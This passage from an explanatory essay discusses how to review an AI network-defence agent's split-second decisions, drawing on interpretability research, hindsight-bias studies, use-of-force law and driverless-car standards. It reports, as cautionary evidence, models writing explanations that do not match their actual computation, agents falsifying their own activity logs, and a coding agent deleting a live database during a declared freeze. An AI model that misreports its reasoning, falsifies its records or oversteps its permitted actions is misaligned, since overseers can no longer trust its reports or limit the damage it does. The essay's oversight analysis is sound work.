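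Nurses at a second hospital agreed about the signs, so the signs are less likely to reflect a belief particular to one ward. But their agreement doesn't prove that a sign predicts infection. That requires comparing babies who have the sign with babies who don't. It is even harder to prove that a particular nurse relied on a sign, because she may have noticed it but been alarmed by something else.

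A hospital training new nurses can often ignore this last problem, because a sign that predicts infection is worth teaching even if the nurse who described it wasn't using it. An overseer can't ignore the problem, because the decision-maker's next decision will depend on the cues they actually use.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Language models can also explain their answers fluently, and some of these explanations are false in the way that Nisbett and Wilson described. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One route through the network estimated the sum. Another worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Combining the two gave 95.

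When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the 6 and the 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. Its training text contains many descriptions of that method, but the method it actually used developed during training without anyone describing it.

Every line of this explanation is correct arithmetic, so a process reward model could give it full marks. A reviewer who trusted the explanation might also predict the wrong kinds of mistake. A child who forgets to carry the 1 will get 85, while a network that slightly misjudges the size of the answer might make a different error.

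An earlier experiment is even closer to the one with stockings. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasons for choosing it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are now old, but the experiment shows why we can't assume that a reason produced an answer just because it supports that answer.

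### Rerunning the decision

A company can rerun a model's decision with one fact changed, such as where the login came from, which an interviewer can't do with a nurse. If the verdict changes, that fact made a difference in this case, and the company learns this without asking the model for an explanation.

The agent records only its classification and the time, which isn't enough to repeat a decision. The company would also have to save the agent's input data and a copy of the version that was running.

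Changing one input at a time can miss cues that back each other up. Suppose the agent isolates any computer that it considers at least 80% likely to be compromised, and that it responds to two cues as follows:

| What the log shows | Probability of an intruder |
|---|---|
| Foreign login and large data transfer | 96% |
| Large data transfer only | 93% |
| Foreign login only | 92% |
| Neither | 6% |

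The agent still isolates the computer if the analyst removes only the foreign login or only the data transfer. She might conclude that neither mattered, although the agent would have left the computer alone if she had removed both.

Testing every combination solves this problem when there are few cues. With *n* cues that can each be present or absent, there are 2ⁿ combinations. Ten cues give 1,024, which would take about five minutes to test at 0.3 seconds a run. Twenty give more than a million, which would take about three and a half days. The agent's speed makes it impossible to supervise in real time, but it also makes testing afterwards fairly quick unless there are many cues.

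The altered cases also have to be realistic. If the analyst deletes the login's location instead of replacing it with another one, the agent may react to the gap, which it never saw in training. She also has to think of the right feature to change. No test that altered only the patients' lungs would have revealed that the pneumonia classifier had learned to recognise hospitals.

### Inside a single pass

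Looking inside the network can reveal cues that nobody thought to change. During a forward pass, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, that the next layer uses. Researchers can save these and train a simple formula, called a *probe*, to read a concept from them. For instance, a probe might learn to tell whether an employee is travelling:

Score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *wₙhₙ*

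The *h*s are the activations, and the probe learns the weights, *w*, from cases where the researchers know whether the employee was travelling. If the score is reliably high for travellers in new cases, the activations contain that information. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this kind of research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from finding information in a network. The agent might register that an employee is travelling and then ignore it, just as Nisbett and Wilson's students remembered the word pairs without crediting them.

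To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers can change its activations. In *activation patching*, they run a model on two inputs, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". They then repeat the first run, but replace some of its activations with those from the second. If the answer changes from France to Italy, those activations help determine the answer. By repeating this for different layers and positions, researchers can work out part of the mechanism.

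Erik Jenner and colleagues used both techniques in 2024 on a network from Leela Chess Zero, playing without search. In positions that called for a particular sequence of moves, they corrupted the network's activations for different squares. Corrupting the squares involved in the player's following move harmed the network's choice of its current move much more than corrupting most other squares did. In positions where the network favored a single line of play, a probe also identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

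So a network that chooses its move in one pass, apparently by pure recognition, was doing something like looking ahead. An observer couldn't have learned this from the move alone, because a network that had memorised similar positions might have chosen the same move. But the researchers had selected positions where looking ahead was useful, and the network may work differently in others.

These methods remain slow and incomplete. The Anthropic researchers who traced the addition estimated that their approach gave a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to handle the failures that matter most for safety. An analyst with 16 isolations to review today could rerun each one with altered inputs, but she could not reasonably expect a research team to trace each one through the network.

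### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

The nurses' signs became useful when other nurses learned them. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried something similar with AlphaZero, a chess program that had learned by playing against itself and was stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap* (2025), they searched its network for ideas that human players might not have and tested whether grandmasters could learn them.

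They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a line that it had considered and rejected. They then searched for a direction in the network's activations, *v*, that consistently separated the two:

*v* · *h*(preferred line) ≥ *v* · *h*(rejected line)

The dot means the same kind of weighted sum that a probe uses, but here nobody had to name the concept first. The search can produce many meaningless directions, so the researchers kept a direction only if a second network could learn it from example positions and AlphaZero's own games captured it better than human games did.

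Four leading grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions and tried to solve new positions. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying the examples.

The study tested only four players on a limited number of positions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, and part of it may have come from the players getting used to AlphaZero's style. The grandmasters also received no verbal explanation of the concepts and had to work them out from examples. This makes the result more interesting for fast decisions, because it suggests that an expert can learn a machine's idea even when nobody has put it into words.

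Like the nurses' training programme, the study is evidence that the extracted knowledge is useful, but it doesn't show that a grandmaster could explain why AlphaZero made a particular move. A security company could try the same with its analysts, by finding cases where the agent's verdicts differ from theirs and testing whether the analysts improve after studying those cases. It would need to check the agent's verdicts first, because analysts can learn its mistakes as easily as what it gets right.

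### Models trained to explain themselves

Some researchers hope to get the model to do this work by training it to describe its own computations. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) first gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, preferences they couldn't have learned from ordinary text. The researchers made up 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights for five attributes. Macbeth might care a lot about low ceilings and slightly dislike natural light. The models saw 50 of each character's choices but not the weights.

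In a separate conversation, where the models couldn't see their earlier choices, the researchers then asked them how heavily they weighed each attribute when choosing for Macbeth. The correlation between the reported weights and the weights behind the models' real choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the preference training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats can't explain the result. After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75.

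These reports passed a version of the observer test, but they describe general tendencies. An analyst who wants to know why the agent isolated one computer needs the weights that mattered in that case. A correlation of 0.75 also means that many individual weights in the reports are wrong.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied the internal steps in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They used existing techniques to identify what various features inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, respond to. A *feature* is a pattern of activations that tends to appear for one kind of input, such as the names of cities. The researchers then trained several models to describe these features and tested the models on features that weren't in their training data.

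A copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 for matching the reference descriptions. Qwen3-8B, from another model family, scored 70. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, or 74 if the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' activations. Self-explanation had a similar advantage when models predicted the effects of activation patching or of removing part of the input.

They interpret this as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. But two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B described its features as well as the copy did, and translation nearly eliminated the gap for the larger model. Part of the advantage may therefore come from a shared internal code. The descriptions also can't be more trustworthy than the techniques that supplied the right answers in training.

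A model can also learn to give correct reports without consulting the internal state they describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) calls this *causal bypass* and found that ordinary training on correct reports produced it. For example, if the defence agent usually reacts to foreign logins, it could learn to write "foreign login" whenever the log contains one, even when something else triggered the isolation. Intervening during training fixed the problem in the paper's experiments. This can help because an intervention changes the internal state but not the input, so a model that relies only on the input will get the answer wrong.

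Other evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. Barez and colleagues cite findings that models predicted their own *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better than other models predicted it for them. They also report that a model can do well on some tests of describing its internal states without access to them, so a high score isn't always evidence of that access.

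A reason from a trained agent is still a useful starting point for the analyst, because she can use it to choose which of perhaps 20 cues to change first. She can rerun the sales department's case with a local login. If the agent no longer isolates the computer, the login made a difference. If the agent still isolates it, the written reason may be false, or another cue may have been enough by itself, and she will have to change more than one fact to find out which.

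## Can review afterwards tell a good decision from a lucky one?

Suppose the analyst reruns the sales department's case and finds that the foreign login led the agent to isolate the computer. She still doesn't know whether the agent was right to act on that login. Searching the computer for an intruder wouldn't settle the question, because the agent acted before anyone could search, and how a decision turns out depends partly on luck.

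Suppose isolating an innocent computer costs the company $10,000 in lost work, and leaving an intruder in place costs $40,000. If *p* is the chance of an intruder given everything the agent could see, isolating costs $10,000 × (1 − *p*) on average and doing nothing costs $40,000 × *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 20%, so isolating is the better decision only when *p* is above 20%.

Now take 200 isolations. In half of them the evidence put the chance of an intruder at 70%, and in the other half at 5%. Investigators would typically find this:

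| Evidence when the agent acted | Intruder | No intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 70% chance (good decision) | 70 | 30 |
| 5% chance (bad decision) | 5 | 95 |

A manager who blames the agent for all 125 wrongful isolations will blame it for 30 good decisions that turned out badly by chance. If she also counts all 75 captures as successes, she will approve five reckless decisions that succeeded by luck. Those five may do more harm in the long run, because developers who train the next version on results will reward it for acting on weak evidence.

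In practice, the reviewer has to estimate the probabilities herself from the log, usually after she has learned what the investigators found.

### When the reviewer knows the ending

Knowing how an event ended changes people's estimates of how likely that ending was. In Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), students in Israel read a 150-word passage about the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read only the passage, while others also read a sentence that gave one of four possible endings as the true one. All then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage.

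In one group of students, those who didn't know the ending gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, while those who had read that the British won gave 57.2%. The experiment also covered a near-riot in Atlanta and the cases of two patients in therapy. In all 24 comparisons, students thought an ending more likely if they believed it had happened, an effect called *hindsight bias*. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points, and fell only to 9.2 when other students were asked to answer as if they didn't know the ending.

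The ending also changed which facts students thought were relevant. One sentence in the passage said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. An analyst who knows there was an intruder could easily do the same when reading the defence agent's log, and see a large data transfer at two in the morning as damning when it would otherwise look like a routine backup.

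Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all the comparisons, the difference was only 0.12 standard deviations. The other failed replication used the same unusual combination of hindsight and depressive symptoms and reports its result in almost the same words, so it may be the same study counted twice. The bias probably exists, but a company shouldn't assume its reviewers will be off by 10.8 points.

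A reviewer can also misjudge a decision when she knows the exact odds. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to judge a physician who had recommended bypass surgery for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add about five years to his life, but 8% of patients died from it. The man survived in one version of the case and died in another. The students rated the quality of the physician's thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable).

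Students gave a physician an average score of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician's thinking was identical. Across seven such pairs of medical cases, scores averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. Misjudging the odds can't explain this *outcome bias*, because the students were given the odds.

Twenty students is a small sample, but this result has held up better than Fischhoff's. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found differences of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original. The original differences may have been smaller because each of Baron and Hershey's students judged both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. In the replication, different people judged the two versions. Even those who said outcomes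 shouldn't count gave higher ratings to decisions that had turned out well.

Knowing the outcome also sways the specialists whom a hospital or court might ask for an opinion. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 anaesthetists 21 cases from their own field in which a patient had come to harm. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one.

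### When the result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey point out that a result is legitimate evidence of a decision's quality when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. In the table of 200 isolations, a randomly chosen isolation is as likely to be a good decision as a bad one. If the analyst can't see the agent's evidence but learns that there was no intruder, the chance that the decision was bad rises from 50% to 76% (95 in 125). But if she has read the evidence and it supported a 70% chance of an intruder, the decision belongs in the top row whatever the investigators found.

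The less a system records, the more its reviewers have to rely on outcomes, which luck affects. If the company saves the network-defence agent's input data so that it can rerun a decision, a reviewer can also use that data to judge the decision without knowing how it turned out.

Medicine has a fairly simple procedure for this. A commentary from AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, recommends that an independent panel carry out a structured assessment of the care without knowing the patient's outcome. A security company could give an analyst the data the agent had when it acted, leave out the investigators' report, and ask her for a probability and a verdict. The company would have to include captures and uneventful cases, because an analyst who receives only failures can guess the outcome. She could read the report afterwards to see whether it mentions something the agent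 could have checked.

### Slow motion

A human reviewer also has to slow a fast decision down to examine it, which may make the decision look more deliberate than it was. In experiments by Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016), people watched surveillance footage of a man shooting a shop assistant during a robbery, either at normal speed or in slow motion. Those who saw it in slow motion judged the shooting to be more intentional.

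The researchers then simulated juries made up of these viewers. According to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #64*, 39 of 1,000 juries were unanimous that the man had meant to kill when they had watched at normal speed, compared with 150 of 1,000 when they had watched in slow motion. That is nearly four times as many, but requiring 12 people to agree magnifies small differences. If each jury was drawn at random, a rise from about 76% to 85% in the share of individual viewers who saw intent would be enough to produce this gap.

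Converse explains in the University of Virginia's *Study: Video Evidence May Be Misleading* that telling viewers how much real time had passed didn't remove the effect. Showing them both speeds only reduced it.

Football referees are a tougher test, since judging fast contact is their job. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) showed 88 elite referees from five countries 60 real tackles, each either at normal speed or four times slower. The referees gave harsher penalties in slow motion, such as a red card where an expert panel had chosen a yellow.

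Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, object that Caruso and colleagues' sports experiment used a single tackle and viewers recruited online. Their own study had 80 elite English officials judge 60 incidents and found no general bias. They called 53.8% of the incidents deliberate in slow motion and 56.3% at normal speed, a difference that could be due to chance. Slow motion made yellow-card fouls look milder and red-card fouls look worse, which arguably means it helped the officials tell the two apart.

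The two football studies edited their clips differently, which may explain some of this. Spitz and colleagues showed the same footage at both speeds. Mather and Breivik made every clip six seconds long, so the slow version showed only a quarter as much of the match and left out some of the build-up. The bias seems real for lay viewers of a violent crime but uncertain for specialists.

Football's rule-makers recommend slow motion for establishing facts, such as where a foul took place, and normal speed for judging its intensity. An investigator could likewise use a millisecond-by-millisecond timeline of the agent's decision to establish which signal arrived first. She should be more careful about using it to decide that the agent "had plenty of chances" to notice something, because the events took only 300 milliseconds, even if the timeline fills three pages.

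### Two seconds on a doorsill

Police officers sometimes decide to shoot within seconds, so courts have had to work out a standard for judging such decisions. In Graham v. Connor (1989), the US Supreme Court held that judges must ask how a reasonable officer would have seen the situation at the time, without "the 20/20 vision of hindsight", and must allow for split-second judgements.

The rule is to judge officers on the facts they could reasonably have known at the time, which excludes later discoveries whether they help or hurt the officer. Connor, the officer in the case, had stopped a man who hurried out of a shop, and it later emerged that nothing was wrong there. FLETC's *Part II*, a training text for US federal officers, explains that holding this against Connor could break the rule, and that excusing him because the man turned out to have a violent record would break it too.

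Critics think the allowance is too generous. ABA Journal's *Doctrine protecting officers for split-second decisions is blamed for more police killings* reports that many criminologists hold it partly responsible for the number of people American police kill.

Some lower courts went further and examined only the instant of danger. In April 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. Less than two minutes into their conversation, Felix told Barnes to get out. Barnes restarted the engine instead, and as the car began to move, Felix jumped onto its doorsill and fired two shots inside, killing Barnes. Felix's head was above the roof, so he couldn't see into the car. He fired the first shot two seconds after he jumped, which left little time to deliberate.

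The lower courts considered only those two seconds. They ruled for Felix because an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). The justices wrote that the inquiry "has no time limit" and that a court can't consider all the circumstances if it has put on "chronological blinders".

Earlier events can count for either side. The justices recalled a case in which police shot a driver whose car had nearly stopped. He had just led them on a chase of more than five minutes, sometimes at over 100 miles an hour, and was still trying to get away. A reviewer who looked only at the seconds when the car had nearly stopped might think the danger had passed.

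The wider view didn't change the result for Felix. In September 2025 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that had used the narrow rule, looked at the whole encounter and again found the shooting reasonable. 600 Camp's *Qualified Immunity, On Remand* (2025) lists what the court took into account, including that Barnes had ignored commands and tried to drive off on a busy freeway with the officer partly inside the car. Judge Patrick Higginbotham wrote the opinion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Backs Officer in Deadly Force Case Using New Test* (2025). In the first round, he had written separately that he would find the shooting unreasonable if he were allowed to consider the whole encounter. A better standard evidently leaves a lot of room for judgement. In Fomby and Fomby's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Barnes's mother asked the Supreme Court to take the case again.

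The justices deliberately left open whether Felix's jumping onto the car, which put him in danger, should count against him. The company with the defence agent faces a similar question. An investigator who looks only at the final 300 milliseconds may conclude that isolating the computer was reasonable on the evidence available by then. She should also ask why the company had set the agent to act on so little evidence, when waiting two more seconds might have brought a record that cleared the computer and the fastest known intruder needs 27 seconds.

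### Thirty-five seconds over New York

Accident investigators, unlike judges, can run the event again. After Captain Sullenberger landed US Airways Flight 1549 on the Hudson River in January 2009, the US National Transportation Safety Board had pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator to find out whether he could have reached an airport.

In 15 usable simulator runs, the pilots turned towards an airport as soon as the engines lost thrust, and they landed safely in eight. Five of the seven attempts at the most favourable runway, at LaGuardia, succeeded. From these results alone, a reviewer could conclude that Sullenberger ditched an airliner he might well have landed at an airport.

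But the simulator pilots knew in advance what was going to happen and what they would do. Sullenberger and his co-pilot first had to realise that they had hit birds and lost both engines, then try to restart the engines and consider where to go. The investigators therefore had a pilot wait 35 seconds before turning back to the same LaGuardia runway, and he failed to reach it.

That single run can't establish the odds of success after a delay, but the argument for Sullenberger's decision doesn't depend on it. Even with no thinking time, nearly half the attempts failed, and a failed attempt would have ended in one of the most crowded cities in the world. The safety board concluded that ditching had given the people on board the best chance of survival. All 155 lived, but the decision would have been just as good if the aircraft had broken up on the water.

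### The competent and careful driver

The investigators estimated that a competent crew needs thirty-five seconds. Regulators of self-driving cars have turned the same idea into a formula. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane. It requires them to avoid at least the crashes that a "competent and careful" human driver could avoid, and its guidance describes that driver in numbers.

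When another car cuts in, the model driver perceives a risk once it has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach full force, a deceleration of 0.774 times gravity. The 1.15 seconds before braking is much shorter than the 2.72 seconds drivers averaged when taking over from automation, because the model driver is already watching the road with a foot ready.

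At 60 kilometres an hour, this driver travels 19 metres before braking and needs 42 metres to stop. If a stationary car comes into view 35 metres ahead, the model driver hits it at about 38 kilometres an hour, so the crash counts as one a competent person couldn't have prevented.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its cars with a different model of a driver who is sober and always looking at the danger. The model's response time varies with the situation. It is measured from the moment events stop matching what a driver would expect, and it is shorter when the evidence builds quickly. A car that brakes hard in front is quickly recognized as a danger, but one that drifts slowly out of its lane may take longer to look dangerous. This is more realistic than using a fixed response time, but someone has to decide when the surprise began, and a difference of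 a fraction of a second can change the verdict.

In 2022 Waymo tested the model of an attentive driver on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona. The simulated driver would have prevented 62.5% of them, and Waymo's software would have prevented 75%. Both figures come from the company's own simulations, but an attentive driver is a high standard, since many people who crash are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

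A real collision in January 2026 showed the model's limits. A child ran into the road from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica. A Waymo taxi braked from about 17 miles an hour and hit the child at under 6. Waymo said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14.

If the model is right, the software did very well from the moment the child appeared. But this moment-of-threat analysis leaves out whether a careful driver would have been driving at 17 miles an hour past a school while parents were dropping off their children. The US road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the taxi had been cautious enough for its surroundings.

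### Should a machine get the same allowance?

Judging a driverless car by a human standard makes some sense, because other people on the road expect it to behave roughly like a careful driver, and a city deciding whether to allow it wants to compare it with the human drivers it would replace.

The standard is much weaker as an excuse for a crash. Suppose a car's software could start braking after half a second. At 60 kilometres an hour, the car would stop within about 32 metres and avoid the stationary car that the model's competent and careful driver hits. If a software fault made it crash anyway, it would still have done no worse than that driver, and a regulator that checked nothing else would miss a preventable crash.

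The law also makes allowance for split-second judgements because officers can't think as fast as the danger develops, are frightened, and can't leave the situation to think it over. None of this applies to the defence agent. Its owners wanted it to be fast, and they could have set it to wait.

Some limits do apply to machines, and a fair reviewer should allow for them. The agent can't use a record that hasn't arrived yet, just as Connor couldn't have known what had happened in the shop. And it had only a few forward passes for its calculation, though that was also a design decision.

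The company can ask what a competent analyst would conclude from the agent's data with 11.5 minutes to think, since she could do nothing in 300 milliseconds. If she would also have isolated the computer, the decision was sound given the evidence. If she would have wanted one more fact, the company can then ask whether the agent could have waited for it or taken an action that someone could undo in time.

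### Three thousand clean reviews

A company can't review all of a system's million decisions at 11.5 minutes each, but it can review a sample, which is statistically promising up to a point.

If a system fails at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

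(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three* and treat 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 clean reviews, the bound is 0.1%, which still allows for up to 1,000 failures in a million decisions.

At five minutes each, 3,000 reviews take one person 250 hours, or about 31 working days. At 11.5 minutes each, they take about 72 working days. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the failures they see, the bound rises to 0.125%. If they instead recognise every failure and find one, it rises to about 0.16%.

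All of this depends on random sampling. *Psychology at the screen* (Walker, Staniforth and colleagues, 2026) looked at 1,520 English Premier League matches in which officials could review decisions on video. Referees went to the pitch-side monitor 250 times and reversed themselves in 95% of those cases. A video assistant had sent them there because the decision looked like an error, so the 250 cases were not a fair sample, and the 95% rate overstates how often referees are wrong. There was about one reversal for every six matches.

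A company's complaints desk selects cases in much the same way, because people report wrongful isolations but not missed intruders. A sample of isolations can't contain missed intruders either, so the company also has to sample the computers that the agent left alone. There are far more of those, and if one in 100,000 has an intruder, 3,000 random checks have only a 3% chance of including one.

Random sampling can also miss rare failures. Suppose the agent works perfectly except during network outages, when half its decisions are wrong, and outages account for one decision in 1,000. The overall failure rate is 0.05%. A random sample of 3,000 decisions will include about three made during an outage, and it has a 22% chance of including no failures at all. The company could then report a clean audit even though the agent is wrong half the time during outages.

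The remedy is to sample the rare situation separately. Reviewing 300 decisions made during outages would turn up about 150 failures, and the company would know on the first day that something was badly wrong. But somebody has to think of outages first, and the situations nobody thought of are the most likely to go untested.

### A good record and a closed freeway

Waymo had both a very good record and a rare failure in 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been on comparable roads.

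On 11 November California nevertheless barred Waymo's taxis from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It suspended driverless freeway trips across the country, for the second time that year, but kept its taxis running on city streets.

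The record and the ban are consistent. The record is an average over 270 million miles, almost all of them ordinary driving, so driving on closed freeways hardly affects it. This episode couldn't have affected it at all, because the analysis counts injuries and nobody was injured. A review based on results would have counted the episode as a success. California instead judged the decisions, and driving around a police roadblock is a bad decision even when the road beyond it happens to be clear.

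The record is also much stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths, and it provides very little evidence about deaths on freeways. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so at that rate one would expect only about three deaths in the distance Waymo analysed.

Someone deciding whether to allow driverless taxis in a city should give the 82% a lot of weight, because it measures what people there care about most. But it doesn't help determine whether the software can recognise a closed road, which has to be tested on many closed roads, real or simulated.

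### Learning from the review

Reviewing decisions can also improve later ones, at least when people make them. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) pooled 46 samples and found that people who talked through their performance afterwards did about 25% better than those who didn't. A later analysis of 61 studies (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) found an average benefit of 0.79 standard deviations, which is large for any kind of training. These averages combine very different tasks and debriefing methods, so a particular company might gain much more or much less.

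Organisations usually review what went wrong. Ellis and Davidi (2005) tested whether reviewing successes as well helps people learn, using Israeli soldiers learning to navigate across country. After each exercise, some soldiers reviewed only their failures and others reviewed both their failures and their successes. The second group improved more. One likely reason is that a success can hide a mistake. A soldier who reaches the right hill after misreading the map has no reason to look at the map again unless someone makes him explain his route. Reviewers who looked only at failures would miss the five lucky isolations in the table for the same reason.

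Hindsight can spoil a debriefing by making the answer seem obvious. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, such as a meeting with Mao. When they tried to recall their estimates months later, they overstated the chances they had given to events they thought had happened and understated the chances they had given to those they thought hadn't. People who believe they expected an outcome have little reason to change how they think. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) calls this a form of overconfidence that leaves people exposed to many future surprises because the past seems to have held none.

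An analyst can guard against hindsight bias by writing down the probability that there was an intruder before she opens the investigators' report. After a few hundred cases, she can check how often there was one when she wrote 70%, without anyone having to rely on her memory.

The defence agent learns nothing from a debriefing, however good the discussion is. A fire officer who hears why the roof was about to collapse will remember it at the next fire, but the agent will make the same decision tomorrow on the same data. The lesson affects the agent only if someone turns it into new training cases or a limit on what the agent may do.

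## Can the judgement be made in advance?

A team can spend months judging the rule behind the network-defence agent's 300-millisecond decisions, and can do so while no attack is under way. Suppose the team spends 500 hours choosing which computers the agent may isolate and testing the agent on recorded alerts. If the agent isolates 16 computers a day, that is about five minutes of human thought for each isolation in the first year.

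A mistake in a rule approved in advance recurs every time the rule applies. A team that forgets about payroll when writing the rule may cut off the payroll office every month, whereas an analyst who misjudges one alert cuts off one computer. Advance approval therefore works best where people can list the situations that matter, test the rule on them, and limit the damage from any they missed.

### What goes into an envelope

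Ghanem limits an action envelope, the set of actions a machine may take without asking, to those that the organisation can undo soon enough to tolerate mistakes. Anything else waits for a person's approval, and if it can't wait, the machine may not do it. An envelope for the defence agent might look like this:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Disconnect an office computer, or move a suspicious file to a locked folder. No deleting, and no action against servers or industrial equipment. |
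| Limits | At most ten computers an hour. At the limit, the agent stops and an alarm calls the analyst on duty. |
| Reversal | One command reconnects a computer within a minute. Staff test it every month. |
| Record | A separate system saves the agent's input, version and action. The agent can't edit the record. |
| Owner | The head of security, by name. The envelope lapses after six months unless she renews it. |

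The hourly limit of ten isolations caps the cost of a fault. If each wrongful isolation costs $10,000, the agent can waste at most $100,000 in an hour. Without the limit, a bad software update could disconnect all 2,000 of the company's computers within minutes, at a cost of $20 million. But an intruder could use up the limit by setting off ten false alarms, so the system has to call in a person as well as stop the agent when the limit is reached.

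Ghanem would let a machine isolate a live production system without individual approval only if the organisation has tested automatic restoration. He also suggests that blocks on internet addresses end automatically after an hour. Applying the same limit to isolation would mostly reconnect intruders, because 14 of 16 daily actions in the simulation of automated isolation hit real targets. It would be better to call a second analyst if nobody has checked the computer within the hour.

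The expiry date and the separate record follow the register of AI agents that Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose in *Who Can Say No?* (2026). They point out that an agent stores an instruction but not its purpose, and keeps running after the person who gave the instruction has moved on. They want another system to keep the record because agents that OpenAI was evaluating in 2026 falsified their own activity logs.

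The envelope also has to be enforced by technical limits, not just instructions. Ghanem describes a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a live database even though the user had declared a freeze on changes. The data survived in a snapshot, and the vendor responded by automatically separating development work from live data. The defence company should likewise deny the agent permission to delete files, rather than just tell it not to delete them.

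### Ten million situations worked out beforehand

Airliners have for decades carried a system that applies a pre-approved rule. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots about nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, advises them to climb or descend. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), only the latest TCAS and the airliner version of its successor, ACAS X, meet Europe's requirement to carry a collision avoidance system.

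TCAS follows a large set of if-then rules. It extends both flight paths in straight lines, assumes the pilot will respond after five seconds, and picks the direction that leaves the most space between the aircraft. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre that leaves enough space. Katz, Moss and colleagues explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) that engineers found these rules hard to improve, because a small change could affect safety and false alarms in ways they couldn't predict.

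ACAS X uses a table instead. For advice about climbing and descending, it describes a situation by five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the advice already given, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. For each situation, the table lists the expected penalty for each available option, including giving no advice, and the system picks the option with the lowest.

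Engineers fill in the table backwards from the moment of a possible collision, a method called *dynamic programming*. Collisions get a very high cost, and advice that disturbs the pilot gets a small one. For each earlier moment, the computer then calculates:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s*′)

*Q* is the expected cost of giving advice *a* in situation *s*, and *c* is the immediate cost of giving it. *P* is the chance that situation *s*′ comes next, and *V*(*s*′) is the cost of the best choice in *s*′, which the computer has already worked out.

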